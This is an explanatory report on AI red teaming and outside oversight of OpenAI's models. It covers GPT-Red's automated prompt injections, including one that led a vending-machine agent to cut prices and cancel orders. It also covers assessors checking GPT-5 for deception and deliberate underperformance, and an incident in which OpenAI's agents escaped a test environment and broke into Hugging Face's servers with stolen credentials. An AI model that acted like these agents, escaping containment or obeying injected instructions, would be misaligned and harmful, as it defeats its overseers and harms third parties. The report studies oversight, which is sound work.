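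OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on prompt injections against GPT-5.1, in scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

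Even if the exact gap is uncertain, 84% against 13% is a big change from the year before. OpenAI does not report how many people tried each scenario, how many attempts each side made, or how much time each had. It also gives no measure of how varied GPT-Red's attacks are, which matters because Tava found that a defender's learning only delays the narrowing. But GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that was new to OpenAI's researchers, so it is no longer safe to assume that only people invent new strategies. An early version of GPT-Red succeeded with this attack more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

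GPT-Red's creators told MIT Technology Review that it is poor at attacks that unfold over a conversation, which people manage easily, and not yet very good at using images. They said that GPT-Red and human testers each find attacks the other misses, and that they sometimes give it a human tester's attack and ask for every variation. Ahmad and colleagues described the same division of work in 2024. Jessica Ji, who contributed to the magazine's article (CSET, *Meet GPT-Red*, 2026), expected human expertise to remain very important and wanted to know where human testing is most needed.

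People can still check a model that has already had automated training. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers attacked GPT-5 Mini before and after it was trained to follow the right instructions when instructions conflict. They could refine their attacks as they went and usually competed for a bounty of about $510. Their success rate fell from 36% of tasks to 12%, although they made more attempts per task against the trained version. The testers were remote workers in the United States, not domain experts from many countries, so the experiment supports using human testers but offers little evidence about Ahmad's case for diverse ones.

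In all these comparisons, somebody had decided beforehand what would count as a failure. GPT-Red's instructions, for example, specify what it can control and what it must achieve. The pharmacist, by contrast, noticed that a foreign brand name could put a patient in danger. No study here measures whether people or models are better at noticing such dangers. Ahmad may be right that people are, but that assumption is untested. Models can also suggest new things to look for, as GPT-4 Turbo did when it proposed goals for Beutel and colleagues.

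Better automation also does little to help the companies that Ahmad said must do their own testing. OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red to itself so that criminals can't use it, but this also shuts out small firms building on GPT-5.6. GPT-Red can't provide the independence that the white paper gives as a reason for inviting outsiders, because OpenAI trains it and chooses its targets.

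## Three events on policy and public oversight, 2024 to 2025

Governments began to rely on red teaming before people had agreed on what it meant. In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary, legally non-binding AI safety commitments to the White House, including one to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. That October, in Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red teaming.

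*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the order's definition of red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". The definition mentions dedicated teams and adversarial methods but does not require outsiders, so a company could have met it with its own staff. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in May 2024, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to disclose how they carry out adversarial testing. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, between the first two of Ahmad's three events.

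### Carnegie Mellon, February 2024

NIST had until 26 July 2024 to produce its guidelines, and Carnegie Mellon University held a one-day workshop in late February 2024 to help. Ahmad sat on the policy and law panel with Katherine Lee of Google DeepMind and Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at the university. The header of the event page wrongly gives the year as 2025, but the white paper about the workshop came out in March 2024.

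That white paper, Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), credits remarks only to "panelists". Ahmad's panel considered outside experts crucial to a thorough evaluation, which is her own view, but Lee or Krishnan may have been the one to say it. The panel also wanted:

- a precise definition of red teaming, so that people could judge whether an exercise had succeeded;
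- staff and procedures within companies for disclosing problems;
- an organisation to receive reports of AI faults, like the emergency response teams that handle computer security;
- a clear division of responsibility between the company that builds a model and those that adapt it.

Ahmad's later remark that companies building on OpenAI's models must do their own testing is one such division, and a convenient one for OpenAI.

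Hoda Heidari, the professor who moderated the panel, had shown earlier in the day why a definition was needed. Her group had reviewed public reports on six red-teaming exercises in the technology industry. Organisations variously used subject experts, a random sample of community members or language models as testers, and some tested once while others tested repeatedly. They often set vague goals, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, which can encourage testers to look wherever faults are easiest to find. Some published examples of their findings, while others considered them too sensitive to release. Many did not explain how they had fixed the problems or whether the fixes worked.

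Heidari's group concluded that red teaming is valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. Hiring more outside experts does not answer this criticism if nobody else can check what they found and what the company did about it.

Heidari therefore proposed questions that NIST's guidelines should make companies answer. Before testing, companies should specify what kind of attacker they have in mind, what would count as success, and how many testers are outsiders. They should record how much time and access the testers get, and whether a real attacker would have more. Afterwards, they should say who can read the report and who can verify it.

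The white paper's conclusions are milder. It recommends a working definition of red teaming that includes its limits, common standards, and tests of whole systems as well as their parts. It calls the mix of backgrounds and expertise in a red team "an important consideration". This supports Ahmad's case for variety but does not require any testers to come from outside.

OpenAI had sent NIST its own advice on 2 February. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, signed the letter, so it is evidence of the company's position rather than Ahmad's specifically. In *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), OpenAI argues for using outside experts on the practical ground that no single organisation can easily hire experts in every field. It also counts lived experience as a form of expertise.

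The letter also describes a study in which outsiders had a different role. To test whether GPT-4 made it easier to plan a biological attack, OpenAI randomly assigned half of the participants to use only the internet and other ordinary sources, and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. Outside biosecurity experts helped to design the tasks and grade the answers. OpenAI found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, too small to be conclusive. The graders were there more to make the scoring objective than to discover new dangers, since OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low score.

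OpenAI told NIST that red teaming alone does not show how likely a model is to cause harm or how severe that harm would be. In the Forum talk, Ahmad described red teaming as a tool for measuring risks over time. Her description is consistent with OpenAI's statement if she meant the automated evaluations that OpenAI builds from testers' findings.

The letter answers many of Heidari's questions about how OpenAI chooses testers and what access they get. It is weaker on publication, because OpenAI says only that it "may" share results in its system cards. The letter does not propose that anyone outside the company should verify those results.

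### Data & Society, February 2025

On 20 February 2025 Ahmad joined a panel about the report by Singh and colleagues, which Data & Society had produced with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit. Data & Society released the recording as a podcast on 3 March. The episode notes, *Red Teaming Generative AI Harm*, list a segment of about seven minutes with Ahmad called "The Value of Human Red-Teaming".

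Two student blogs describe the discussion, but neither gives Ahmad's argument separately. *Blog 5* (2025) credits the speakers as a group with the view that human judgement can catch things testing would miss, and with comparing AI to the Titanic, which sank despite its safety protocols and the many people who checked its plans. The other blog, *Blog Post 5*, mentions that Ahmad worked on red teaming before ChatGPT existed and focuses on the human side of that work. Given the title of her segment and the white paper she had published three months earlier, she very probably defended human judgement. Neither student records what examples she used or how she replied to the other panellists.

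#### The testers' work

Tarleton Gillespie of Microsoft Research spoke next, about labour. He compared red teaming with content moderation, which can also damage workers' mental health. In both, he said, companies promise good results without showing how people achieve them, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. He had raised similar concerns two months earlier in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024).

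Red teaming may be harder on people than moderation in one respect, because a red teamer has to get the model to produce harmful material, while a moderator usually judges a post someone else wrote. *When Testing AI Tests Us* links some of the mental health risks specifically to playing a malicious person.

Ahmad argues for more human testing, which means more people doing this work, so Gillespie's objection is awkward for her. Her white paper recommends fair pay and mental health support, but the panel pointed out that AI companies also hire vendors to do red teaming. OpenAI used testers from Scale AI for GPT-4o's image generator. Without common standards for these jobs, a recommendation from OpenAI is little evidence of how a vendor treats its workers.

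According to *Blog Post 5*, the speakers also saw an advantage in having no standards after Trump revoked Biden's order, because companies could experiment and gradually settle on the best methods. The student replied that some companies might do nothing, or treat testers badly to save money. This worry seems justified, because companies can only learn which methods are best if they publish their results, and Heidari's group had found that many publish little.

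#### The public's part

Briana Vecchione, a Data & Society researcher and co-author of the report, spoke about participation and accountability. She and her colleagues had interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that members of the public could evaluate only systems that companies had already built and had no direct say over systems still in development. They asked whether the public was "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They also saw some value in the events, which taught people how AI models fail.

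This criticism applies less to the experts OpenAI invites. The company told NIST that it involves them as early as is reasonable and that their findings can influence whether it releases a feature. But the experts usually receive a model OpenAI has already trained. They can say that it gives bad medical advice, but the invitation does not give them a vote on whether OpenAI should sell a medical chatbot at all.

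Experts also cannot settle every question about how a model should behave. A pharmacist can tell OpenAI that an answer about a drug is wrong, but how frankly a chatbot should discuss illegal drugs with a 16-year-old is partly a question of values, and parents, teenagers and doctors may all disagree about it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics* notes that technology companies' own employees accept that they should not decide such questions alone. Ahmad's public input projects partly reflect that view.

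#### Testing the company as well as the model

Singh and colleagues also argue that AI companies have borrowed only part of red teaming. AI red teaming mostly consists of writing prompts and studying the replies, while military and security red teams often examine an organisation's habits and decisions as well as its technical systems. Research on disasters such as the Challenger space shuttle accident supports this broader approach by showing that ordinary routines can contribute to catastrophic failures.

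That is a serious gap in OpenAI's programme. A chemist who tests GPT-4o for dangerous advice cannot tell from its answers that staff had only a week for the catastrophic-risk tests. A red team in the older sense could have asked who set the launch date and what would have happened if a test had failed.

Data & Society had been making a related argument since its 2023 paper *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability*. The paper concedes that red teaming works well for finding specific technical weaknesses, but holds that it cannot assess the harms that arise once people use a system in ordinary life. It adds that red teaming tends to favour people with advanced technical skills. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network partly addresses this by not requiring experience with AI.

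Ranjit Singh, who co-led the 2025 report, warned in Siegel Family Endowment's *Ranjit Singh reflects on the possibilities and limits of red-teaming for AI* that relying on red teaming alone creates a false sense of safety. He wants companies and governments to combine it with external audits, impact assessments and ways for people to seek redress. Ahmad has also said that red teaming is not enough, so their views on the method are closer than they may appear. It is harder to settle how much power outsiders should have over the company.

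### The SoLaR workshop and the move to third-party assessment

Ahmad was due to speak in October 2025 at a workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) in Montreal, part of the language-model conference COLM, but she probably did not give the talk. In July, SoLaR's *Speakers & Panelists* listed it as "Third party assessments and assurances for deploying safer AI systems". On 9 October, the day before the workshop, the home page of SoLaR (2025) named three other invited speakers but not Ahmad. There is no published abstract.

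OpenAI published its own account of external assessment on 19 November. The post does not name Ahmad, so it is not evidence of what she said in her talk, but it does show how much outside assessment the company was willing to accept. It describes independent evaluations, in which outside organisations apply their own methods and reach their own conclusions, along with reviews of OpenAI's methods and trials by subject experts. The table compares ordinary external red teaming with the assessment described in the post.

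| Decision | External red teaming | Third-party assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsiders? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who chooses the method? | OpenAI sets the task, though testers may explore freely | The assessor, in an independent evaluation |
| Who draws the conclusion? | OpenAI's staff, from the testers' reports | The assessor |
| Who decides what to publish? | OpenAI | The assessor writes, but OpenAI must approve |

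The assessor, not OpenAI, now draws the conclusion and can say that the company's claim is wrong. For GPT-5, outside organisations examined whether the model could work on its own for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Some received versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

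Outside experts can also put pressure on OpenAI by reviewing its methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a criminal might achieve. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat this work. OpenAI instead gave assessors its methods and results, and over several weeks they recommended changes. It adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. Readers could see where the assessors and the company disagreed, which is better evidence of independence than any of OpenAI's older red-teaming examples.

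One contract excerpt that OpenAI published requires assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research, and does not limit that approval to checks for confidentiality and accuracy. It also treats results from unreleased models as confidential. Another excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work on models that are already public. The restrictions are therefore tightest before a model's release, when a warning would be most useful.

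In practice, OpenAI has let several assessors publish, including Apollo Research and Irregular. But the published reports don't show whether OpenAI held back others or whether any assessor softened its findings to keep its access.

Government testers are less exposed to that pressure because they do not depend on AI companies for income. In July 2025 a team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, looked for security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf online. OpenAI described this as a collaboration to find and fix vulnerabilities. NIST's work with the company continued after Trump revoked Biden's order, though CAISI still needed OpenAI's cooperation.

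Giving outsiders more access also carries risks. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had been running hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline, but a set-up mistake let the models reach the public internet. OpenAI said it wanted independent laboratories to keep testing its models safely. The accident gives the company a legitimate reason to impose security rules on assessors, but strict rules could shut out small organisations that cannot afford to meet them.

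### Auditors and dismissals in 2026

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. On 3 December they agreed to deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

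In the 2023 commitments, companies promised testing by independent experts. The accord instead provides for an auditor to monitor safety, which is closer to third-party assessment than to red teaming. But the accord is also voluntary, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines.

Each company will also hire its own auditor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow professional standards that their clients do not write. AI auditing has no standards as well established. In October 2024 Ahmad said the field lacked a clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust, and setting a deadline for hiring an auditor does not create that framework.

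Ten days after signing the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, but Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

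OpenAI had itself brought in METR after a serious incident that OpenAI revealed in July. Its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information the three had mishandled.

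Neither the Reuters story nor the Associated Press report names Ahmad or connects her to the accord or the dismissals. The public facts do not show which account of the dismissals is right. OpenAI may have had good reason to protect some information, even from an evaluator it had invited. But METR needed records and explanations from people inside OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, because it could not have done so by sending prompts to a model. The three researchers wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, an outside assessor could have a contract, a budget and full access to the model and still not learn what the staff know.
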